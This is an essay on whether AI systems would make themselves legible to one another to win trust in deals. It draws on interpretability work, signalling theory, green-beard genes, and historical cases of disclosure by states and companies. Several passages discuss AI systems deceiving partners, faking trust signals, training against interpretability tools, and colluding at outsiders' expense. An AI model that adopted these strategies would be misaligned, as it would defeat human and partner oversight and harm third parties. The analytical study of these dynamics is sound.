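The last row assumes a fixed budget of compute. A system that needs 100 times as much compute for the same work effectively loses 99% of its budget. Even in the favorable case, the deals would have to be worth more than everything the system owns. If a weaker system also got proportionally smaller deals, its remaining 1% would have to grow a hundredfold to make up the loss. No plausible gain from trade is that large, although the gain from avoiding a war that would destroy the system might be.

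The concept layer has a much lower c than the weight-sparse design, but the table makes it look better than it is by using the same q for both. If a partner could check the relevant claim only 5% of the time by reading Steerling's concepts, V would have to exceed 100% even with c at 4%. The concept layer fails because it lets a partner verify too little. The weight-sparse design reveals more, but its c is 99%, and even that may be too low for a fully legible system, since nobody has shown that a weight-sparse model's goals are readable.

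### Does legibility have to stay expensive?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. She argued that a large set of equally good models probably includes some readable ones. If she is right, a developer who picks an opaque model may simply not have looked for a readable one.

The weight-sparse experiments partly support Rudin. A readable model matched an ordinary one at predicting code, but it needed at least 100 times as much compute. Rudin's argument is about accuracy. A bank that scores loan applications can ignore the compute its small model uses, but an AI system that competes with others for resources has to take compute into account. The argument also doesn't cover how to find the readable models. Steerling's designers had to choose a list of concepts and label a vast amount of text before training.

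Others expect readable models to stop needing extra compute, since a network with fewer active connections should also run faster, but current chips gain little from the kind of sparsity that made OpenAI's circuits readable. That sparsity is at the level of single weights. Other kinds do save a lot of compute. Many large models consist of blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each word, which is efficient because the weights inside each block are still dense. Combining the two kinds of sparsity might help, and Gao and colleagues list this as future work.

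Some evidence suggests that efficient models are already fairly orderly. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes results from the company Goodfire on mixture-of-experts models. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the models' prediction error by only 2.9%, and most neurons appeared to have a single function. If this holds for the most capable models, c could be lower than the weight-sparse figures suggest, because developers would be starting from more orderly models. But testingthewaters points out that people originally wanted interpretability so they could anticipate behavior in unfamiliar situations. Explanations that work on typical text might fail on the inputs a rival would choose.

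A more pessimistic view is that legibility is a matter of degree, so a system that insists on highly readable successors always gives something up by rejecting messier ones. This loss might shrink but stay above zero for a very long time, and even a small loss matters if it compounds. If each generation of readable systems builds the next, and each ends up with 5% fewer resources than it could have had, then after ten generations they have only about 60% of what they would otherwise have.

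The fixed overhead that Madsen and colleagues found is compatible with this view. They also kept the list of concepts the same while the models grew. More capable systems may need more concepts to describe what they are doing, and the researchers hope to reach millions of concepts. A list 100 times as long would make the layer roughly 100 times as big, so it would no longer be negligible even in the largest models.

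The penalty for making models readable could still disappear if capable AIs discovered compact principles of intelligence that worked better than today's trained networks. The experiments so far don't rule this out, but they show no sign of it either.

### Reading a network after training

An AI system can avoid redesign and keep all its capability if its partners learn to interpret it as it is. The partners must then do the analysis.

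Early tools for this lost much of the information. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a simpler relative of the crosscoder and describes the activity in a single layer. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a language model has to continue from this description instead of its own activity, its performance usually falls to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The original model still performs as well as before, but a partner relying on the description would miss much of what the model does.

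In another approach, Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. They found the signal in the sparse model that distinguishes double quotation marks from single ones and reversed it. When they translated this change into the ordinary model, it became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. An opaque system could use such a companion to explain a narrow but important part of its behavior, such as whether it deceives, though its partners would have to check that the companion matched it in that respect.

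A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce, and large AI companies have become less ambitious about seeking one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was turning toward more practical work. Anthropic's team described a similar change on December 3, 2026. It had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but was now concentrating on research likely to help safety work within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

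Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this. These monitors matter more as models solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a first line of defense.

One tool of this kind is the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a good lens might show "Texas" in the middle layers before the model answers "Austin". To estimate how activity in a middle layer affects later results, the lens averages over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that mostly discards the positions that give poor readings and finds such intermediate steps more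 reliably.

These tools were not designed for deals between rivals. A developer can use a monitor that misses some problems, because it also has other safeguards and can retrain the model. But a rival about to hand over its resources needs to know about the rare case in which the other system would betray it.

A capable AI might be much better than today's researchers at interpreting neural networks. Some people expect that such an AI could examine another network more easily than the network could hide its intentions. That is plausible when the examiner has far more compute, but less so between equals, when the network being examined has had years to prepare and the examiner has only the length of a negotiation.

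Suppose, though, that after-the-fact reading becomes good. Let r be the chance that a partner can check a claim about the network without any redesign. Redesign then only adds the difference between q and r, so it pays if

(q − r) × V × (1 − a) > c

In the favorable case (q = 1, V = 10%, a = 0.2) with c = 4%, redesign brings in 8%, twice its cost, if nobody can read the opaque network (r = 0). At r = 0.5 it breaks even, and at r = 0.6 it brings in 3.2%, less than its cost. Better reading tools can therefore remove the incentive to redesign long before they become perfect. At r = 0.6, partners could still check 60% of claims about systems that nobody redesigned, up from none at r = 0.

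Competition would then stop favoring systems designed to be legible, but AI would be more transparent than before. Anyone with a copy of a network and a good enough tool could also examine it against the system's interests. A system with something to hide would have a reason to make itself harder to read, perhaps by training against the tools its partners use. The partners could respond by refusing to deal with any network their tools fail on.

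## Green-beard genes and signals that can be copied

A dishonest system can make itself hard to read, or it can be a mimic, showing the signal of a cooperator without being one. Biologists and economists have studied mimicry for decades, partly to work out why it doesn't ruin every useful signal. The red fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*, uses one signal that has lasted.

In fire ant colonies with several queens, a queen's survival depends on the gene Gp-9, which has two variants, B and b. For *Selfish genes* (1998), Keller and Ross removed young queens from colonies collected in Georgia, let them begin to mature, and put them back. Workers attacked 65 of the 101 queens that had two copies of B, and none of the 618 that had at least one b. In a separate experiment where nobody interrupted the attacks, every attacked queen died within 15 minutes.

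Most of the attackers carried b themselves. About 83% of the workers clustered around attacked queens had it, compared with 59% of workers in the population. Workers with b weren't simply more aggressive, since they were no more common than expected among workers that attacked ants of another species. The attackers seem to recognize BB queens by scent. Keller and Ross rubbed ten workers against BB queens and ten against queens with a b, then returned the workers to their nestmates, which killed four of those rubbed against BB queens and none of the others.

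The biologist William Hamilton had predicted such genes in 1964. Biologists call them green-beard genes because Richard Dawkins later imagined a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else with a green beard. Such a gene has to produce a marker, enable its carriers to recognise it, and make them treat animals with the marker better than those without it. The gene then helps copies of itself to spread, even among animals that are otherwise unrelated. The fire ant version works by harming queens that lack the marker. A colony's output depends more on its number of workers than on its number of queens, so when the BB queens die, the other queens leave more offspring.

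*Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* explains that a cheat, a mutant with the beard but not the helpful behavior, would receive help without giving any, so it would spread. A green beard can last only if one gene, or a group of genes that are always inherited together, produces both the marker and the behavior.

Later genetic work found such a group in the fire ant. The b variant belongs to a supergene, a stretch of chromosome whose many genes the ants inherit as a block. *Biased social chromosome transmission in males of the fire ant Solenopsis invicta* (Hettesheimer, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence. Paired chromosomes normally swap pieces when an animal makes eggs, which would eventually separate the genes for the scent from those for the killing. In the fire ant, parts of the chromosome are reversed, which largely prevents the swap. Hamilton had suspected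 that a green beard might need "something like a supergene".

Because the block stays together, it keeps harmful mutations along with the useful genes. Males that carry it weigh about 6.1 milligrams instead of 7.1 and are less fertile, and queens with two copies of b die young. Those early deaths are the main reason b hasn't replaced B. Keller and Ross suggest that the need for such a drawback also explains why biologists have found so few green beards. Without one, a green-beard gene should soon spread to the whole population, leaving no individuals without the marker to be treated differently. *Selfish genetic elements* lists other cases in yeast and slime moulds.

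### The secret handshake

Economists reached the same problem through game theory. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), Arthur Robson considered a population stuck in a poor but stable way of playing a game. A few mutants appear that send a signal that doesn't lower their payoff, and watch for it in others. They play as everybody else does against anyone who doesn't signal, so they lose nothing, but they play the better way with each other. This gives them an advantage, so they spread. Robson called the signal a secret handshake.

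Robson's argument concerns games in which the better way of playing is also stable. In one such game, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. If a stag is worth more than a hare, a hunter who trusts the signal and finds a partner has no reason to abandon the hunt. Mimics don't arise, because they would gain nothing. AI systems in a situation like this could coordinate through announcements that take little effort, and their internals wouldn't matter.

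The Prisoner's Dilemma is different. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that handshakers can invade a population of defectors there too, but that mimics can then invade the handshakers. The payoffs used earlier show how: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector against −1 for the cooperator it exploits. Suppose the population consists of:

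- **handshakers**, a share h, who signal, cooperate with anyone who signals, and defect against everyone else;
- **mimics**, a share m, who signal and always defect;
- **plain defectors**, who never signal and always defect.

If players meet at random and signalling is free, handshakers earn 2h − m on average, mimics earn 3h, and plain defectors earn 0.

| Handshakers | Mimics | Plain defectors | Handshakers earn | Mimics earn |
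| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0% | 99% | 0.02 | – |
| 99% | 1% | 0% | 1.97 | 2.97 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | −0.70 | 0.30 |

At first the handshakers earn slightly more than the defectors around them, and they take over. Once everybody signals, the signal no longer distinguishes handshakers from mimics, so the players are back in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating. A mimic therefore earns 1 more than a handshaker, whatever the proportion of each.

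Mimics eventually make up the whole population and earn 0. If sending the signal reduces the sender's payoff even slightly, plain defectors do better than mimics because they don't send it, and the population returns to where it started. A group with a new handshake can then begin the cycle again. Wiseman and Yilankaya found that as mutations become very rare, the population cooperates half the time on average.

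This result is less favorable to the argument about AI than the simulations in which DupocBot always survived. The programs in those simulations could read what their opponents would do. Here players respond to a sign, and competition rewards players for showing it whether or not they have the trait it is supposed to indicate.

### Where cooperation lasts

When mutations were more frequent, cooperation sometimes lasted for long periods in Wiseman and Yilankaya's simulations. It did best when mutual cooperation paid much more than mutual defection and exploiting a cooperator paid only slightly more than cooperating. But in some cases a larger reward for exploitation raised the level of cooperation.

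Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011), in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, modeled a finite population whose signals had no fixed meaning and found that a larger number of available signals favored cooperators. Once mimics copy one signal, cooperators can switch to another.

Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated this pursuit with 1,800 agents and 100 signals of varying cost. Each agent inherited a tendency to send certain signals and a list of the signals it would cooperate with. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation survived but never became dominant, and in most encounters one agent cooperated while the other exploited it. Costly signals persisted if they brought enough cooperation to cover their cost, until their success attracted exploiters. In a game like the stag hunt,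 nearly everyone cooperated, and the population settled on a few low-cost signals.

Abolhasani and colleagues also tried to explain the results with a simpler model, in which an agent's signal was unrelated to how the agent responded to others. This model could not sustain any cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The full simulation could, because agents that shared a rare signal tended to be relatives that also cooperated with agents showing it. Each new signal acted as a green beard until mutation separated the signal from the behavior.

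Agents also cooperate more readily if they keep meeting the same neighbors. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) finds that even signals that take no resources to send can support cooperation in such populations. Researchers disagree about how much of this cooperation is due to the signals. *Homophily, heterophily and the diversity of messages among decision-making individuals* describes simulations in which agents that cooperate only with their own kind made up 75% of a population arranged on a grid. In a comparable population that mixed at random, they made up 23% and defectors 61%, which suggests that the grid was the main reason they spread.

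Handshakes can arise without anyone designing them. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* describes strategies trained by an evolutionary process to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Several learned to signal by defecting at a set point in the match, then cooperated with opponents that did the same. Each such defection is risky, so the training favored as few as possible. It also favored none on the first move, because some opponents would respond by defecting for the rest of the match.

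None of this pushes agents toward being readable in general. A secret handshake works best while outsiders don't know it, so a new one is more useful than a widely known one. If AI systems identified each other mainly by signals, competition could favor private codes that changed often. These would be harder for people and other systems to follow than a fixed public code.

Agents can escape the cycle by ignoring the signal and responding to what their partners did in the past. In the model from *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), a population that does this can remain stable, whereas mimics who use the handshake and always defect eventually destroy cooperation among handshakers.

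### Making a lie cost more than it brings in

The standard account of honest signals comes from the economist Michael Spence, who studied how job applicants show employers that they are able. A degree can be good evidence of ability even if students learn nothing useful, as long as less able people find it much harder to get one. In biology, Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea, the handicap principle, which says that a weak animal can't bear the burdens that a strong one carries easily. Alan Grafen later put this principle into mathematical form. Abolhasani and colleagues note that later theorists concluded that honesty depends on how much a sender would lose by cheating, so an honest sender doesn't have to waste anything.

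The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the distinction matters. Suppose A cooperates with anyone who sends a certain signal and defects against everyone else. An honest cooperator gains 2 by sending it, because both sides then cooperate instead of defecting. A cheat, who sends the signal and then defects, gains 3. The signal is reliable only if sending it lowers an honest sender's payoff by less than 2 and a cheat's by more than 3. If it lowered everyone's payoff by 2.5, only cheats would send it.

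So an AI system can't prove its good intentions just by using the extra compute a legible design requires. OpenAI's weight-sparse models need at least 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones, whatever they are trained to do. Using that much compute shows that a system had the resources, but it would separate honest systems from deceptive ones only if deceiving partners were much harder with a legible design than with an opaque one. That depends on what partners can read.

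A signal can also be reliable because nobody can separate it from the trait it advertises. Robert Frank argued in 1988 that human emotions work like this. Sympathy and guilt make people keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them, and these feelings show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake. Someone who visibly has them is a safer partner, so the feelings can benefit that person overall even though they rule out profitable betrayals.

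The evidence that people can read these signs in practice is weaker. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* reports that people could not identify defectors from a casual conversation. There is also a theoretical problem, because the more people trust a hard-to-fake signal, the more a mimic gains by faking it. Evolving a gene or a facial muscle that fakes the signal might take many generations, but an AI developer could train a system directly to reproduce a trusted sign and then copy the result to every other system it runs.

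### Preferences that others can see

Frank's idea has a more general form in a branch of economics that studies how preferences evolve. An agent acts on its preferences, but the payoffs it receives determine whether its type becomes more common. So an agent might value cooperation for its own sake and still do well, as long as that preference changes how others treat it.

Suppose some agents prefer cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting it, but still defect against defectors. If all agents can see each other's preferences, two of these agents will recognise each other, cooperate and each get a payoff of 2. Ordinary agents get 0, so the cooperative preference spreads. It works like a secret handshake that mimics can't copy, because the signal is the preference itself.

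If nobody can see preferences, an agent with the cooperative preference loses its advantage. It gets no better treatment than anyone else, and ordinary agents can exploit it whenever it cooperates. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2007 that when agents observe each other's preferences with high enough probability, only efficient outcomes, those with the highest total payoff, can be stable. This is probably the closest economic theory comes to the claim that legible agents win. But the result assumes that preferences are visible and doesn't address whether agents would evolve to make them visible.

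*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) addressed part of this gap by letting the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. In its model, greater cognitive sophistication directly reduces an agent's fitness but gives it some chance of deceiving a less sophisticated opponent. If the deception succeeds, the deceiver sees the opponent's preferences and chooses what the opponent believes the deceiver will do. If it fails, or if both agents are equally sophisticated, each sees the other's preferences.

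The outcome depends on a single number, the effective cost of deception. For each level above the lowest, let k be its cost and q its chance of deceiving an opponent at the lowest level. The effective cost is the smallest value of k / q among all these levels. Heller and Mohlin prove, under mild conditions, that an efficient outcome is stable if and only if

gain from deviating < effective cost of deception

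In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the gain from exploiting a cooperator is 3 − 2 = 1. Suppose, as an illustration, that agents can buy two levels of sophistication:

| | Cost (k) | Chance of deceiving (q) | k / q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modest | 0.3 | 20% | 1.5 |
| Advanced | 0.6 | 80% | 0.75 |
| Advanced, if partners check better | 0.6 | 50% | 1.2 |

Without better checks, the effective cost is 0.75, so cooperation isn't stable. An advanced mimic gains 1 in 80% of its encounters and bears a cost of 0.6, for an average net gain of 0.2. Better checks raise the effective cost to 1.2, and the same mimic loses 0.1 on average. Cooperation is then stable, even though half the attempted deceptions would still succeed. Nobody attempts them, because everyone in a stable population stays at the lowest level, which has the lowest cost.

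Mutual defection isn't stable in this model, even when deception is easy, because visible cooperators can still invade. The population therefore has no stable state, which resembles the handshake cycle more than a steady move toward honesty.

By this formula, partial legibility looks more useful for AI than it did in the earlier discussion of proofs. A partner wouldn't need to be certain of a network's goals if its tools for reading the network made deception unprofitable. But the gain from deviating grows with the stakes. If a betrayal were worth 100 instead of 1, an attempt with a cost of 0.6 would have to succeed less than 0.6% of the time to be unprofitable. A merger is the extreme case because each side hands over everything, and reading tools good enough for routine trade could be useless for it.

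The model assumes that agents are visible without any effort and that deceiving others takes resources, and both assumptions favor cooperation. The reverse is true of neural networks, since ordinary training already makes them opaque and making them legible costs extra money. Heller and Mohlin stress that much depends on what agents see when nobody is deceiving.

They also assume that a single ability determines how well an agent deceives and how well it detects deception, so equally able agents never deceive each other. This is doubtful for AI systems, because a network prepared in advance for inspection has an advantage over its examiner.

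### Badges and mechanisms

An AI system's parts are much easier to separate than an ant's genes. A developer can copy a component from one system into another, or change how a system behaves without changing anything that partners look at. So a signal is particularly fragile if it is reliable only because it has so far accompanied good conduct.

Membership of a model family is one such signal. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* notes that AI agents may know little about each other except that they share a base model or a developer. If agents built on one model usually cooperate, treating the shared model as a green beard might work for a while. But anyone who can train a copy of the model further could make it exploit the others, and it would still belong to the family. Further training would then have separated the signal from the cooperative behavior,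 just as the swapping of chromosome pieces can separate a gene for green beards from a gene for helping those who have them.

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues studied a more precise kind of recognition in 2023. In their games, each program chooses its action based on a single number that measures how different the other program is from itself. Suppose A and B both cooperate if the difference is below 0.1 and defect otherwise, and A then switches to a program that always defects. If the switch raised the difference to 0.4, B would defect too, and A would get 0 instead of 2. If it raised the difference only to 0.05, B would still cooperate, and A would get 3.

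The measure can be fairly crude. If a defecting program passes as similar with probability p, it gets 3p on average, which is less than 2 if p is below two thirds. When betrayal yields 20, though, p has to be below 10%. The measure also has to detect the differences that affect behavior. Two networks may differ in millions of weights and behave identically, while a small change to a few weights could make a network betray its partner on one rare input. A count of differing weights would rate the harmless pair as less similar than the dangerous one.

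This is the difference between a badge of legibility and the mechanism that selects a system's actions. A badge might be a certificate, a file that lists the system's goals, or a layer of neatly named concepts. A mimic can display any of these without changing how it acts. To pass an inspection of the mechanism itself, it would have to change that mechanism, and if the inspection is thorough, it would have to become a cooperator. This is why mimics can't exploit DupocBot, which acts only on what it can prove about its opponent's code.

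Publishing a network's weights doesn't yet expose the mechanism in this sense, because nobody can read the system's goals from them, and the system could run different weights later. Published weights are therefore also partly a badge, but they are more informative than most badges because partners can run the network and look for inputs that make it misbehave.

Which designs competition favors therefore depends on what partners can check. If they can check only badges, a legible system takes more work to build than one that copies the badge, and gets the same deals. The copies would spread until partners stopped believing the badge, and the legible systems would then lose their reward along with the mimics. Partners would need tools that examine the mechanism before that happened. If they came to trust badges first, developers might have little reason to build the designs that the badges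 were supposed to indicate.

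## States and companies that opened their books to win credit

A lender has to judge what a borrower will do after receiving the money, and anyone deciding whether to cooperate with an AI system has to make much the same judgment about it. Governments and companies have tried to win over lenders by opening their accounts to inspection. Long records of interest rates and share prices give some idea of what they gained.

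### England's debt before and after 1688

Stuart kings treated their lenders badly. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes a loan of about £100,000 that James I raised in London in 1617, for one year at 10%. At the end of the year he paid the interest but refused to repay the loan. The lenders then received nothing for several years, and the Crown cut the rate to 8% before repaying them in 1628. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt.

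By 1688 the English government owed about £1 million, or 2% to 3% of a year's national output. It could borrow only small sums for short periods, at 6% to 30% interest, while Holland was borrowing £5 million long term at 4%. Then the Glorious Revolution replaced James II with William and Mary, on terms that Parliament set.

North and Weingast argue that these terms made the Crown's promises believable. Only Parliament could approve new taxes, and it could veto spending and audit the accounts. The king needed Parliament's consent to change a loan's terms, and many members represented people with money to lend. He could no longer dismiss judges for ruling against him. He also knew that Parliament's side had overthrown two kings in the previous forty years.

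The government also changed how it borrowed. It assigned a new tax to cover the interest on each long-term loan. From 1694 it borrowed through the Bank of England, which would have had to stop its own payments if the government had stopped paying interest. A king who defaulted on an old loan would therefore have had trouble drawing on a new one.

| Year | Government debt | Interest on new long-term loans at about that time |
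| --- | --- | --- |
| 1688 | £1.0 million | No long-term loans |
| 1695 | £8.4 million | 8% to 14% |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1710 | £21.4 million | 6.25% |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3% |

Debt reached about 40% of national output within nine years, mostly to pay for a war against France. North and Weingast point out that a borrower who suddenly wants much more money would normally pay a higher interest rate. The rate fell instead, which suggests that lenders had come to see the government as a safer borrower.

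### How slowly lenders responded

Critics have focused on the interest rates. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and political instability. British rates also moved with Dutch rates, so some of the later fall probably had nothing to do with Parliament. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh concluded that financial markets don't reward institutional reform in the short run.

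Gregory Clark made a different objection in 1996. According to Koyama's *Political and Institutional Development in England* (2026), Clark found that the return on English farmland stayed stable through both the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution. Rents in the Dutch province of Zeeland, by contrast, fluctuated in wartime. Pincus and Robinson's *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?* reports that Clark inferred from the lack of any sudden fall in interest rates that private property in England had been secure since at least 1600. This is a serious problem for North and Weingast's wider claim that the revolution made all property safer. It is less of a problem for their claim about public debt, because a king could leave private land secure and still cheat his bankers.

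Newer evidence also supports them. *The Stop of the Exchequer and the Secondary Market* (2019) follows the price of the debt on which Charles II had stopped payment, which investors went on trading. When Parliament authorized new payments, the debt's yield fell below what it had been when Charles was paying interest, even though holders had by then received nothing for years. A lower yield means buyers paid more for the same promised income. Since the debt was the same, this is better evidence about trust than the rates on new loans, which also depended on how much the government was borrowing for its wars.

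So lenders probably did trust the new government more, but it took decades for the government to borrow as cheaply as Holland had in 1688. *Institutions, Deficits, and Wars* suggests that a reform may take a long time to become credible, or that reform itself is gradual. A similar delay would weaken an AI system's incentive to redesign itself. Suppose legibility takes 4% of a system's resources every year and eventually brings in 8%. If partners wait ten years before they offer better terms, the system breaks even only after twenty, and it might not survive competition that long.

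### Audits that lenders could act on

Pincus and Robinson show that Parliament's right to audit spending was not entirely new, contrary to North and Weingast. A tax act of 1624 included financial oversight, Parliament set up a Committee of Accounts in 1644, and Charles II had to accept a similar commission in 1667. Although his accounts were open to examination, he stopped paying his creditors five years later.

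Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, explains that Parliament could do little if it disliked what an earlier audit found, because it had granted James II most of his revenue for life. It granted William III the customs taxes for only six months at first, then for another six months, one year, four years and five years. Cox estimated that the present value of the revenue Parliament could threaten to end was about 7% of James's annual income and 69% of William's.

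Cox argues that without this power to punish, Parliament would have wasted its effort in specifying how the Crown should spend money and checking that it complied. Parliament was willing to grant far more once it had the power. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685. They had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700, and the increase also gave lenders more reason to expect repayment.

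Who controlled public finances also mattered. Stasavage (2015), in *What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt*, collected interest rates for 31 European states between 1250 and 1750. City-states borrowed more cheaply than kingdoms, and within city-states the rate was about 4.7 percentage points lower when merchants, the main lenders, held a majority on the governing council. Councils that lost their merchant majority still controlled spending, taxes and debt, so oversight alone doesn't explain the difference. Stasavage couldn't fully rule out that sudden economic crises both drove merchants from power and raised interest rates.

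In France, greater control by a representative assembly made default more likely. In 1576, the king asked the Estates General for taxes to pay his debts. The majority, who came from the provinces, saw the taxes as a transfer to Parisian lenders and refused. In Britain between 1688 and 1715, the government's borrowing costs closely followed the size of the Tory majority in the House of Commons. Tories were mostly landowners who owned little of the debt but paid the taxes that serviced it.

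An AI system that opens itself to inspection will therefore probably gain little unless its partners can act on what they find. They might withhold the next payment or hand over resources in stages, but neither is possible in a merger.

In Stasavage's evidence, the most successful borrowers relied on taxes that fell mainly on people with little political voice. Two AI systems that can rely on each other's promises could likewise profit at the expense of others outside the deal.

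### Kings who preferred to stay unreadable

The English case fits poorly with the idea that a system will redesign itself once the gains are large enough. The Stuarts were desperate for money, but they refused when Parliament repeatedly offered it in return for limits on royal power. Instead, they used forced loans and sold monopolies and titles. James I promised to sell only a fixed number of baronetcies at £1,095 each, then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

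Opening the accounts and submitting to Parliament would have ended the kings' chance of ruling as they liked, which they valued more than cheap credit, so their refusal wasn't simply shortsighted. The figures for compute and test scores in the discussion of readable language models leave out this kind of loss. A system that becomes legible may also have to give up plans that depend on secrecy. For a system with such plans, c could be very high even if the technology were free.

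Other people imposed the constraint, and William accepted it along with a throne and the money for a war he wanted to fight. The historian Anne Murphy, whose work Hodgson (2016) discusses in *1688 and all that*, argues that even after 1689 the government did not volunteer credible commitments, and investors had to demand them. For AI, this suggests that legible designs would come more from selection by whoever controls the resources, such as developers, customers or stronger AI systems, than from voluntary redesign.

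### Foreign companies in New York

A company can choose stricter rules more easily than a king can. In the 1990s many foreign companies listed their shares on American stock exchanges. They had to file regular reports with US regulators, reconcile their accounts with American accounting rules, and accept that shareholders could sue them in US courts.

In 2004, the finance researchers Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz compared foreign companies whose shares traded in the United States with companies from the same countries whose shares did not, using data from the end of 1997. They measured Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. It was about 16.5% higher for all the companies traded in the United States, and 37% higher for those on the major exchanges, which required the most disclosure.

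Doidge and colleagues explained this by what controlling shareholders give up. Someone who controls a company can, for example, sell its products cheaply to another business he owns. A US listing makes that harder, so a controlling shareholder will agree to one only if the company has good enough uses for new capital. Companies with better prospects are therefore more likely to list, and part of the premium reflects prospects they had before listing.

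Later studies tried to separate the two. In 2008, Juan Carlos Gozzi, Ross Levine and Sergio Schmukler followed about 9,000 companies from 74 countries, some of which had gone to international markets. The q of those that had gone abroad rose in the year before the move and the year of the move, then fell sharply the next year, erasing the gains. This suggests that companies go abroad when investors already think well of them, and that the move adds little lasting value.

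Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz replied with new data in 2009. They found a premium for US exchange listings in every year from 1990 to 2005, even after controlling for lasting, unmeasured differences between companies. Listings on London's main market brought no premium in any year. The two studies can be reconciled because Gozzi and colleagues counted many kinds of international move, while the premium seems to be specific to American exchanges. The London result is the most useful here because companies that listed there also became more visible to foreign investors, and this alone doesn't seem to have raised their value.

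It is less clear how much the American rules constrained foreign companies. Jordan Siegel reported in 2005 that US regulators and small shareholders had rarely enforced the law effectively against them, and that some Mexican insiders had taken assets without being punished. Companies that got through a downturn with a clean record gained lasting access to finance, though this may have been due more to their reputation than to the law.

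Legibility was also reversible. In 2007 US regulators made it easier for foreign companies to leave US markets and stop reporting. Doidge and colleagues found that the companies that left between 2002 and 2008 had been growing more slowly and needed less capital than those that stayed. An AI system might similarly make itself legible while it needs partners and stop when it no longer does. Parliament's short grants protected it against a king doing the same, because he always needed another grant soon.

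### When silence counts as bad news

If opening the books raises a company's value, why would any company keep them closed? In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published versions of an argument, known as unravelling, that no company should keep its books closed. The argument applies when a seller can prove its quality or stay silent but can't lie.

Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. If no seller discloses its quality, buyers pay 50, so every seller above 50 gains by proving its quality. The remaining sellers average 25, so buyers pay them 25, and those above 25 now want to disclose too. This continues until every seller except the worst has disclosed.

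If disclosing costs a seller 10, the process stops earlier:

| Round | Price for silence (free disclosure) | Who gains by disclosing | Price for silence (cost of 10) | Who gains by disclosing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | Above 50 | 50 | Above 60 |
| 2 | 25 | Above 25 | 30 | Above 40 |
| 3 | 12.5 | Above 12.5 | 20 | Above 30 |
| 4 | 6.25 | Above 6.25 | 15 | Above 25 |
| End | 0 | Everyone above 0 | 10 | Above 20 |

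A seller of quality 20 gets 10 either way, because disclosing earns it 20 minus the cost of 10 and staying silent earns it the average of the silent group. In this example the cutoff is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 nobody discloses.

Becoming legible may take something closer to a share of an AI system's value than a fixed amount. If so, unravelling is complete when disclosure takes less than half of each seller's value and never starts when it takes more than half. The 4% for Steerling-8B's concept layer would then be low enough, if the layer let partners check what they care about, while the 99% for weight-sparse models would be far too high.

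Unravelling also requires buyers to know that a silent seller could have spoken. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, list uncertainty about this among the known reasons for it to fail. It is an especially important one for neural networks, most of which could not prove their goals even if they were perfectly trustworthy. To see the effect, suppose disclosure is free for those who can do it, but a share s of sellers can't prove anything, whatever their quality. Those who can will disclose only if their quality is above

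100 × √s / (1 + √s)

| Share of sellers unable to prove anything | Quality above which the others disclose |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 9 |
| 10% | 24 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 49 |

When 90% of systems are opaque, opacity gives little reason for suspicion, so a mediocre system that could prove its quality can avoid doing so without standing out. This gets harder as legible designs spread, so the pressure on the remaining systems would start weak and grow, at least where only one side has to prove its quality. Systems of above-average quality would have a reason to become legible first, even while most others are opaque.

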